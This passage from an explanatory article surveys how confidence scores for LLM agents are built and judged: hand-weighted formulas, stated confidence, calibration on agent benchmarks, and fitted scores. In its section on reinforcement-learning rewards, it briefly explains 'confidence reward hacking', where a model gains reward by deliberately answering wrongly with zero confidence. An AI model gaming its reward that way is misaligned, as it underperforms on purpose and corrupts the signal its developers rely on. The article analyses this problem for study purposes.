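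A one-tool plan with one partial match and partial support therefore gets 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If nothing supports the answer, the score is 0 whatever the other factors are. The software then tries again with a summary of what failed, and abstains if it runs out of attempts. It returns any answer that has some support, along with the score, so in practice only a score of 0 blocks an answer.

One drawback of multiplying the factors is that the score falls as the developer adds more of them, even if each one is high. Three factors of 0.9 give 0.73 and six give 0.53, so a threshold that suits one version of the formula won't suit the next. The factor values are also chosen by hand, such as 0.7 for partial support, so the product isn't a probability even though it is calculated like one. With the values that Jonnalagedda and colleagues list, a one-tool plan can get only seven different scores,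 none of them between 0 and 0.56. Their main experiments measure how often the agent's answers are right but don't report how well *c* predicts whether an answer is right.

The node factor takes the minimum of its features, which also stops a strong feature from hiding a weak one. The result doesn't shrink merely because the formula has many parts. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for grading agents' trajectories, offers both a weighted mean and a minimum over the steps, and recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks where any failed step is disqualifying.

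Many real formulas mix these methods. Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search*, built a search assistant for the website of the National Bank of Egypt. They start with a weighted sum of six features:

- the top result's ranking score (0.25);
- whether the results belong to the right category of banking service (0.20);
- how sure the software is of what the customer wants (0.15);
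- the mean score of the top five results (0.15);
- how well the scores agree (0.15);
- the diversity of sources (0.10).

If the software assigns high confidence to its guess about what the customer wants but the page's metadata doesn't match that guess, it multiplies the sum by 0.55. The final score is 75% of the result plus 25% of a keyword score. If the final score is below 0.42, the software doesn't answer.

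The multiplication is evidently meant to push mismatched results below the threshold, but it barely does so when the match is otherwise strong. A mismatch with otherwise perfect features would score 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125, just under the threshold, and a keyword score of 0.03 would be enough to raise it back to 0.42. Rayyan and colleagues also have a separate rule that refuses to answer when the software's confidence in the customer's intent is at least 90% and the top result is from the wrong category. This rule never applied in their test of 220 queries.

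The software judged 214 of those 220 queries answerable. The team had recorded the expected page for 210 queries, and that page came first for 166 of them. Even if all six refusals were among the other 44, the gate passed at least 38 queries with an unexpected page on top. Some of those pages may have contained the answer, and the team says its score is not a calibrated probability. Still, the gate passed 97% of queries, while the expected page came first for 79%, so it isn't filtering much.

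A simpler solution is a rule that overrides the score. Layerup, which sells agents for insurance underwriting, describes one in its documentation, *Confidence Engine*. The software combines five weighted scores and subtracts penalties for problems such as illegible scans. In the example settings, it resolves a case automatically if the score is 90 out of 100 or more, queues it for optional review from 75 to 89, and sends anything lower to a senior underwriter. If the software can't evaluate a critical fact, the case goes to the underwriter whatever its score.

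### EverydayGPT's formula

Nahal's EverydayGPT, which runs on an ordinary computer processor, has two ways to answer a question. It can copy text from the documents it retrieves, which takes about 45 milliseconds, or it can have a small language model write an answer, which takes about 5.9 seconds. A composite score of the copied answer decides between them:

*c* = min(1, 0.3 × words/25 + 0.4 × overlap + 0.3 × *η*)

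*Words* is the length of the copied answer, *overlap* is its keyword overlap with the question, and *η* is a bonus of 0.3, 1.0 or 1.5 for being the right type of answer. If *c* is at least 0.5, the user gets the copied answer. If *c* is lower and the retrieved documents are close enough to the question, the software calls the language model. Otherwise, it refuses.

The table below applies the formula as printed to three invented answers. It is arithmetic, not a result that Nahal reports.

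| Copied answer | Length term | Overlap term | Type term | Score | Released at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words, no overlap, lowest bonus | 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.69 | Yes |
| 76 words, no overlap, lowest bonus | 0.912 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 (capped) | Yes |
| One word, correct, no overlap, highest bonus | 0.012 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.462 | No |

With this formula, any answer of 35 words or more passes, even if it shares no keyword with the question and is the wrong type. This happens because the formula caps the total but not the length term, so length can contribute far more than its nominal weight of 0.3. If the developer capped words/25 at 1, the 50-word answer would score 0.39 and fail. The type bonus has a milder version of the same problem, since it can add up to 0.45, more than keyword overlap can, despite its smaller weight.

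(One-word answers are probably rare in EverydayGPT, because it picks out whole sentences. Failing the gate also doesn't discard the answer's content for good, since the language model may produce it again a few seconds later.)

It isn't clear how Nahal's weights were chosen. The paper attributes them to a grid search on 50 development questions, which means trying every combination of values on a list, but the list contains five thresholds and no weights.

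On 500 questions, EverydayGPT's answers had a mean F1 of 0.226, compared with 0.171 for the language model alone and 0.210 for a standard system that always retrieves documents before generating an answer. A version that Nahal describes as never calling the language model got 0.224, almost the same as the full system. (That version has a threshold of 1.0, which under the printed rule should send nearly every question to the language model, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.) With thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, F1 stayed between 0.213 and 0.226. Either the two routes produce answers of similar quality, or the score is a poor way to choose between them.

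The speed advantage is also uncertain. Nahal calculates a mean of 930 milliseconds per question by assuming that 15% of questions need the language model, but the results table gives a mean of 6.00 seconds, slower than the 5.62 seconds for the language model alone.

None of these results compares *c* with correctness. The closest is an audit of 300 answers that found no claim unsupported by the retrieved text, but it did not measure whether high-scoring answers were right more often than low-scoring ones. Nahal does not claim to show this, and identifies a learned confidence estimator as the most important improvement to make.

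### Why developers use one anyway

Nahal uses a formula because the routing decision has to take less than a millisecond, which leaves no time to call a language model. Katta, who wrote a small library for scoring agents' responses, similarly argues in *Score Your Agent's Responses With a 0.0-1.0 Rubric* that using a model to judge answers is slow and expensive, and often gives different results when run twice. Katta's library adds up the weights of the checks an answer passes, so the same answer always gets the same score. Katta says the library can't check whether a stated salary of $95,000 is true.

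Anyone can also see what each factor contributed to the score. In Layerup's sample record, a tax return gives an applicant's income as 142,000 and an employer's letter gives it as 118,500, and the record shows that this conflict lowered the score by 22 points. An underwriter who disagrees with a low score can check the specific deductions behind it.

Katta's article happens to show how useful it is to be able to read the formula. Its example answer supposedly scores 0.75, but the printed code gives 0.60. The check for whether the answer addresses the question, worth 0.40, only looks for the question's first word in the answer. The question begins with "What", and the answer, a sensible sentence about average salaries, doesn't contain that word, so it fails the check. A reader can find this mistake in a few minutes without any data, but would find it much harder to spot an equivalent mistake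 in a score that a language model wrote.

The most principled argument is about independence. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, compare it to a financial audit, in which the auditor examines the receipts instead of asking the company whether its transactions were legitimate. A model that is wrong about the answer may be wrong about its own reliability for the same reason, whereas a formula outside the model doesn't depend on the model's opinion. (In practice many formulas let some of that opinion back in. Guérard and colleagues include the strength of the model's judgment, and one of Layerup's five inputs covers signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning, such as hedged phrases.)

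Anbalagan and colleagues use their formula to show users which of an agent's sources shaped its answer. Each source's score combines its similarity to the answer (weight 0.40), its average similarity to the agent's reasoning steps (0.30), the share of those steps it resembles (0.20), and how few steps separate it from the answer (0.10). They say the weights "encode a prior", meaning a belief held before seeing data. When they tested the score as a measure of influence, removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing a low-ranked one. Of 50 participants, 92% found the ranking helpful. These results don't show that the score measures correctness, because a false source can also strongly influence an answer.

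In the same system, a seemingly minor adjustment to the weights can change a source's label from "Low" to "High". Some sources have no reasoning steps to compare with, so two of the four features are zero. The software then moves their weight to the other two features, giving similarity to the answer a weight of 0.80 and closeness a weight of 0.20. In one demonstration, an agent giving career advice drew on a student's social media profile, which had 0.68 for similarity and 1.0 for closeness. The profile scores 0.74 ("High") with the adjusted weights, but would score 0.37 ("Low") with the original ones. The adjustment is reasonable and visible in the published formula, but it was not derived from data.

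Most of these advantages also apply to a weighted sum with fitted weights, which is just as fast and repeatable and has weights anyone can read. They are reasons to prefer either kind of formula to the model's stated confidence. Only one favours hand-set weights over fitted ones: setting weights by hand requires no graded answers. That matters only if the weights are good enough to use.

### Dawes's argument for rough weights

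The best argument for a hand-weighted formula comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are fitted statistically to predict the outcome as well as possible, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, a decision to make them all equal, or a random draw. Dawes claims that improper models predict well, often better than experts and sometimes better than proper models.

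The evidence comes from studies in which people or formulas predicted an outcome from the same kind of information an expert would have. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights per study, fixing only whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

| Outcome predicted | Cases | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
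|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students, Illinois | 90 students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, Oregon | 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They also beat fitted weights in the two small studies, but lost clearly in the one with 861 patients. (The Oregon judges were an admissions committee, and only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, so the 0.19 is shaky.)

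Dawes explains the results by what other researchers had called a "flat maximum", where small changes to the best weights hardly affect the predictions. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated features on the same scale, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. If the features are positively correlated, the sums are even more alike.

Fitting has a drawback too, because weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance and would differ in another sample. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) explains this in terms of bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, since they are almost never the true ones, but they don't vary between samples because they aren't estimated. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per feature before they beat equal ones. For a formula with five features, that means 75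 to 100 graded answers, which a team could collect in a few days. Howard Wainer thought equal weights were beneficial in almost any circumstance, but Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that this was true only in very limited situations.

Meyer and colleagues average stated confidence and repeat-answer agreement, which is a modern example of an equal-weight model. The average suits Dawes's argument well because both features run from 0 to 1 and there is good reason to expect each to rise with correctness. Meyer and colleagues offer it as a baseline for testing whether agreement adds information, not as a recommended score.

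Dawes's evidence is about ranking. Correlation doesn't depend on whether the scores are too high or too low overall, and Dawes defends using it by arguing that most such decisions involve choosing the best candidates from a group. Releasing the top 60% of answers through a gate is that kind of choice, but the argument doesn't justify reading a composite score of 0.69 as a 69% chance of being right.

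The argument also requires the features to be put on a comparable scale before anyone weights them. Dawes calls equal weighting without this step "nonsensical". EverydayGPT's word count is uncapped, so it does not meet this requirement.

More importantly, the developer has to know whether more of each feature makes a correct answer more or less likely, and that direction has to hold whatever the values of the other features. Suppose two uncorrelated features on the same scale each have a correlation of 0.3 with correctness. Adding them with equal weights gives a score with a correlation of 0.42. Doubling one weight by mistake lowers this only to 0.40, but getting one sign wrong lowers it to zero. The admissions committees had good reason to think that higher test scores went with better grades, but it is far less obvious that longer answers are more likely to be correct.

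Finally, the formula can only rank answers whose features differ. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a hand-weighted score for a database agent could not rank answers at all, because every answer it scored had already passed the agent's checks and so had nearly the same features.

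## The case for asking the agent how confident it is

A formula can give a right answer and a wrong one the same score because both pass the same checks. The model's input often includes information that distinguishes them. For example, if the shop's assistant finds two return policies, one of them out of date, the number of cited passages is the same whichever policy it uses. But the model's input includes both dates, so it can take them into account when it reports its confidence.

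Asking also requires no features, weights or graded answers. Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that asking is therefore often the only practical method for an agent built on a commercial model. Vendors usually hide the token probabilities and the internal states that a fitted probe would read, running every step several times costs too much, and a new product has no graded runs. Asking adds a line or two of output per step.

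The developer can also ask the agent about things that are hard to count. Matsnev's agents state two numbers at each step, one for how likely the chosen action is to help and one for how much the user's request leaves unsaid. "Find me a shirt" gives no size or colour, so the second number should be high. When that number passes a threshold, the software makes the agent ask the user a question. Matsnev tested this on simulated household chores, with details deliberately left out of half the requests. Averaged over five models, the F1 score for asking at the right times, which penalises both needless and missed questions, was 73% higher than with a prompt that requested a single confidence number.

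### Early evidence of self-knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave the idea much of its early support. It found that, with suitable prompts, large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could to some extent judge whether their own claims were valid. According to Lin and colleagues, the study also found that training on human feedback could make the models' confidence reports less reliable and more overconfident.

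Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that even after such training, the confidence a model stated was often better calibrated than its token probabilities. Later work, including Xiong and colleagues' *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), mostly found that models were moderately overconfident and tended to give round numbers.

Token probabilities have another weakness in models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the token C becomes very likely, however weak the reasoning was (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*).

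Some evidence also suggests that a model's stated confidence is connected to what it does next. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each earning $1 for a success and costing $1 for a failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline were close to optimal given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high, so the models earned less than they could have. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half of them, but every model's average estimate stayed above 50% even after it had seen its own failures. Some models, notably several versions of Claude Sonnet, learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose.

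### Before, during and after the work

If an agent estimates its confidence before it starts, the system can send a hard task elsewhere instead of attempting it. The system can use an estimate made during the run to stop an attempt that is going badly, and one made afterwards to decide whether to accept the result.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared all of these on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Three leading models of the time wrote the fixes. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, then estimated the chance of success under one of four conditions:

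- before the work, it could read the issue and browse the code but not run or change anything;
- during the work, it read the record of the run up to the 25%, 50% or 75% point;
- after the work, it reviewed the finished fix;
- in a variant of the last condition, its prompt told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate after the work | AUROC before / after / after bug-finding | ECE before / after / after bug-finding |
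|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |

All three models were far too confident, and faulty tests can't explain the whole gap. Even if the tests had rejected a correct fix in all of the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI considers broken, the true success rates would be at most about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' estimates.

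The best Brier scores among the individual prompts were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 (lower is better). As probabilities, the stated confidences were less accurate than a constant equal to each model's success rate, which would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished fix, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty (for GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after), so they could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it had no way to look up the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw tidy code and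 gave 82%, but the fix failed.

Barkan and colleagues' larger test also suggests that seeing the work helps less than expected. They asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only four ranked their tasks significantly better at the end than after the first call.

Estimates made during the work changed a lot without becoming much more informative. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on successful runs as on failed ones. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in which agent gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second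 agent to read a partial record. Half-finished work may look worse to a reviewer than to the agent about to finish it.

The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration for every model. One failed fix was a one-line change that added a field to a search. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later function would drop the field from the results, and gave it 25%.

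For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the prompt lowered the estimates almost as much on good fixes (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12). Platt scaling can make that kind of correction without an extra review, and it reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. The AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled estimates must have stayed close to the 35% base rate.

For the other two models, the prompt lowered estimates more on bad fixes than on good ones, by 0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude. That suggests the search for bugs found real information, but neither difference is statistically significant. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is probably worth paying if the developer has no graded outcomes for rescaling the estimates.

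### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The overconfidence is huge partly because SWE-bench Pro is hard. Michael and colleagues, at Berkeley and the University of Southern California, preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models on question sets ranging from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. The models answered single questions rather than working as agents. Their average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy was only 58.6%, but most were underconfident on the science questions, which were easy for them.

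Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes much less with difficulty than accuracy does. Accuracy therefore falls below confidence as questions get harder, which leaves people overconfident, and rises above it as questions get easier.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone, since different sets of questions also differ in other ways. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

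On this test, the stated confidence of the five models sold as reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. This is among the best evidence that a model can state a useful probability. But LifeEval is an easy case because the question includes the width of the margin, while a bug report rarely includes how hard the bug will be to fix.

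*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents on harder tasks, such as configuring a server by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The paper compared GLM-5.2, which it classes as a frontier model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the 100-task benchmark TBLite, the average estimate was too high by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are harder than TBLite's, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

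The weakest and strongest models reported nearly the same average confidence on TBLite. Adding each model's gap to its success rate gives an average confidence of about 80% for Qwen3.5-9B and 86% for GLM-5.2, but they solved 42% and 73% of the benchmark. On one task, both reported 88% confidence, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A system that runs the small model first and calls the large one when the small one reports low confidence would have kept that task with the small model.

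Even GLM-5.2's estimates were not very useful as probabilities. Their Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, while always predicting the model's average success rate would have scored 0.20 or better.

The hard-easy effect also makes stated confidence harder to correct. If the shop rescales the numbers using easy questions, where they are too low, the correction will raise them. It will then make the numbers worse on harder questions, where they are already too high.

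### Searching and running code

The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tools, with a prompt explaining how to use a tool, and with both that prompt and training in using the tool. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To compare the three settings on the same questions, they averaged the model's confidence over only the questions it got wrong in all three.

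Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.86 without tools to 0.91 with the prompt and 0.97 with the training. Running code had the opposite effect. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.91 and 0.89 across the same three conditions. The other datasets, one for search and two for code, showed the same pattern.

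Xuan and colleagues attribute this to what the tools return. A search almost always returns text, which may look relevant even if it doesn't contain the answer. A program that crashes or prints an impossible result gives the model a definite sign that something is wrong. With the prompt alone, the code tool also made the model worse at mathematics, so some of its lower confidence may reflect failed programs. Training raised its accuracy above the level without tools, from 63.4% to 77.0%, and confidence on the wrong answers fell further, which fits their explanation better.

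The pilot tested only one very small model, and the tool always changed together with the subject, so it can't fully separate the effect of search from the effect of factual questions. Code also helped only to a limited extent, since a confidence of 0.89 on wrong answers would still pass most gates. But the result is still a concern for the shop, because its assistant works mainly by searching policy pages.

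### Numbers that say little

In some settings, an agent's stated confidence hardly varies from task to task. Before starting work on SWE-bench Pro tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave confidence estimates that averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three newer models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities and report a confidence with each mark. Corsi and colleagues judged the confidences uninformative and left them out of their analysis. All three models marked the weakest work too generously and the strongest too harshly, errors that a good confidence score could have flagged.

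Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, studied agents that analyse a dataset to answer a yes-or-no research question. For each of 11 datasets, they ran OpenAI's Codex agent 100 times with changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as new column names, irrelevant extra columns or a remark from the user about the expected answer. They also ran it on shuffled data with nothing to find. On six datasets, a "yes" was not well supported, even though a single run could give that answer.

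The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusion was across the runs. One likely reason is that each run has no record of what the other 99 concluded, which is information that repeating the analysis supplies. This comparison doesn't test calibration against correctness, because a stable conclusion can still be wrong.

### Checking the number along a run

An agent that works in many steps can state its confidence in each step or in the whole task. Multiplying the step scores can give the wrong probability for the task even when each score is exactly right, as in the earlier coin example. Lin and colleagues measured this error in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with runs of up to 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that computes a route to the goal, so they could count a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining route.

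For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying together the average accuracies of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance that all 20 are correct, but all 20 were correct in 62% of runs. Over 50 steps, the predicted figure was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Correct steps tend to occur in the same runs, so multiplying even perfect step scores would have made the runs look worse than they were.

The stated step scores were imperfect, and multiplying them can instead make the score for the whole chain overconfident. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, the calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains because the overconfidence compounded.

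It is simpler to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. To evaluate these forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which pairs each checkpoint's forecast with the run's final outcome and computes the ordinary ECE over all the pairs from all runs. The measure requires only a grade for each finished run. A run with 50 checkpoints counts 50 times, so Lin and colleagues also compute a version that weights every run equally.

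TC-ECE pools all the checkpoints, which can hide overconfidence at later steps. On 300 HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-32B had a TC-ECE of 0.125, which looks moderate, although its forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth and last. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the average forecast minus the success rate at each step, with its sign.

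The model was overconfident late in runs partly because it didn't lower its forecast enough when a run went long. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that hit the six-step limit only 13%, so a run still going after five steps will probably fail.

A program that only counts steps can use this fact. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to graded runs with the step number as its only information, and compared it with the agents' forecasts:

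| Agent and task | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step count | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

On HotpotQA, the differences were too small to be conclusive given the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better. Llama's forecasts ranked the checkpoints worse than chance, probably because its confidence rose as a run went on and most of the late checkpoints came from failing runs.

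Lin and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the HotpotQA test with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its runs took only 2.7 steps on average, so the step count ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and the stated forecasts ranked them clearly better. But the forecasts were overconfident at every step, and their TC-ECE of 0.248 was twice that of the smaller model.

The calibration comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because only the step-count model had graded runs to learn from. Using graded runs to rescale the agents' stated forecasts removed most of their pooled calibration error but didn't usefully improve the ranking. For Llama, the best rescaling was almost a constant.

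The ranking comparison is also flawed, because much of the step count's AUROC comes from comparing an early step of one run with a late step of another. At any fixed step, the count is the same for every run, so it can't help the shop decide at the start which cases to hand to an employee. A stated forecast could help with that if it were good enough in the first few steps.

### Training agents to give better numbers

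Supporters of stated confidence can reply that most of these agents never had any training in reporting it. Reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it towards the attempts that earn the most reward, can include the confidence number in the reward. A method called RLCR, from 2025, uses

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier loss, so honesty pays best. An honest report on an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so the model gains from being accurate as well.

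If the developer gives the second term too much weight, a model can get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. Suppose the weight is 3. A model that has an even chance of being right and honestly reports a confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can happen on practical datasets, and derives conditions that rule it out.

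Xuan and colleagues worried about a milder problem with RLCR. At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one, which may slow learning. Their alternative adds a confidence term to the reward for correctness in such a way that every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. Training three small search agents this way cut ECE by up to 68% and kept accuracy close to that of agents trained for accuracy alone. AUROC rose by up to a relative 17%, which rescaling the confidence scores could not have achieved. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to state two confidences, one in the evidence and one in the answer, so that an answer well supported by an outdated page need not get a single high score.

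*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) bases the reward at every step on how well the agent's confidence predicts whether the whole task will succeed, whereas the rewards above compare confidence with an answer. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld with several versions of the reward. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

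Much of that improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. To look for a more useful gain, Hathidara measured how well confidence ranked the first three steps, where a step count is no better than chance. AUROC on those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and 56% to 66% did afterwards. The success rate for all attempts was 20%.

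A confidence number can rank well because it picks out the tasks the agent can do, or because it picks out the better attempts at the same task. Hathidara separated the two by having the agent try each task several times. Between tasks, the early AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although the gain was statistically significant for only one version of the reward. Between attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after, with no significant gain. The agent had mainly learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. (In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve the ranking of attempts over the first three steps, by 0.07.)

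This would be enough for the shop to pass difficult cases to an employee early, but not to pick the best of the assistant's four attempts at one case. Training also removes much of the appeal of asking, since it requires access to the model's weights and many graded runs. A developer with those grades could instead fit a separate score and leave the agent unchanged.

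## The case for fitting the score to graded outcomes

Fitting a separate score treats confidence as an ordinary prediction problem. It requires grading many past answers, but nobody has to guess how much weight to give a cited passage, and the agent doesn't have to assess itself.

Suppose a shop employee grades 1,000 of the assistant's past answers. The developer uses 600 to fit the weights, 200 to choose the gate's threshold and 200 for a final test. The developer should run that test only once, because changing the features after a disappointing result and testing again would start fitting the score to the test answers.

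*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stops an agent's run early if it looks likely to fail. The software picks the best of 46,656 combinations of settings, and with that many tries, some combination will look good by luck. If a user needs a guarantee, the method therefore fixes the chosen combination and checks it on runs not used in the search. The method also keeps all attempts at the same task on the same side of each data split.

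When few answers have been graded, each one can be used for both fitting and testing, at different times. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* divides its runs into five parts, then fits on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. It chooses the settings using a further split within the four fitting parts, so the test part never influences them.

### Turning a raw score into a probability

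The usual way to fit the weights is logistic regression. It models the probability that an answer is right as σ(*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*) and finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that make the observed grades most probable. Increasing a feature by one unit multiplies the odds that the answer is right by *e* raised to that feature's weight. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, because *e*^0.7 is about 2.

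Platt scaling is logistic regression with a single feature, the log-odds of an existing score. Isotonic regression assumes less about how the score relates to correctness. It maps each score to the observed share of correct answers at that score, and merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher score has the lower share.

Here is an invented example in which the shop's composite score takes only four values:

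| Raw composite | Answers | Correct | Share correct | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The best Platt fit is *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 1.58. For a raw score of 0.6, the log-odds are 0.405, so the new score is σ(0.80 × 0.405 + 1.58) = σ(1.90) = 0.87. Isotonic regression merges the answers scored 0.4 and 0.6, because a smaller share were correct at 0.6 than at 0.4, and gives all 100 of them a new score of 0.82, the share of them that were correct.

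Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it suits small samples, but it is wrong if the true relationship isn't a sigmoid curve. Isotonic regression can fit any rising relationship, but it also fits noise. If all 50 answers at 0.8 had been right, it would have relabelled them as 1.0.

Both methods keep the answers in order, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates. Refitting the feature weights can change the order. Suppose the composite is the plain average of two yes-or-no features, whether the assistant found the order and whether a policy page supports its answer. The shop grades 50 answers of each kind:

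| Order found | Page supports answer | Correct | Composite | Refitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 25 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 45 of 50 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 45 of 50 | 1 | 0.9 |

The composite gives 100 answers the same score of 0.5, and rescaling can at best change that score to 0.70 for all of them. Logistic regression gives the first feature a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 2.20, which separates the more accurate half of that group from the less accurate half. This raises AUROC from 0.68 to 0.74 and allows a gate with a 90% accuracy target to release 100 answers instead of 50.

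### A probe on the model's internal state

The features can be things a person wouldn't think of counting. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next token. A probe is a small model fitted to predict something else from those numbers.

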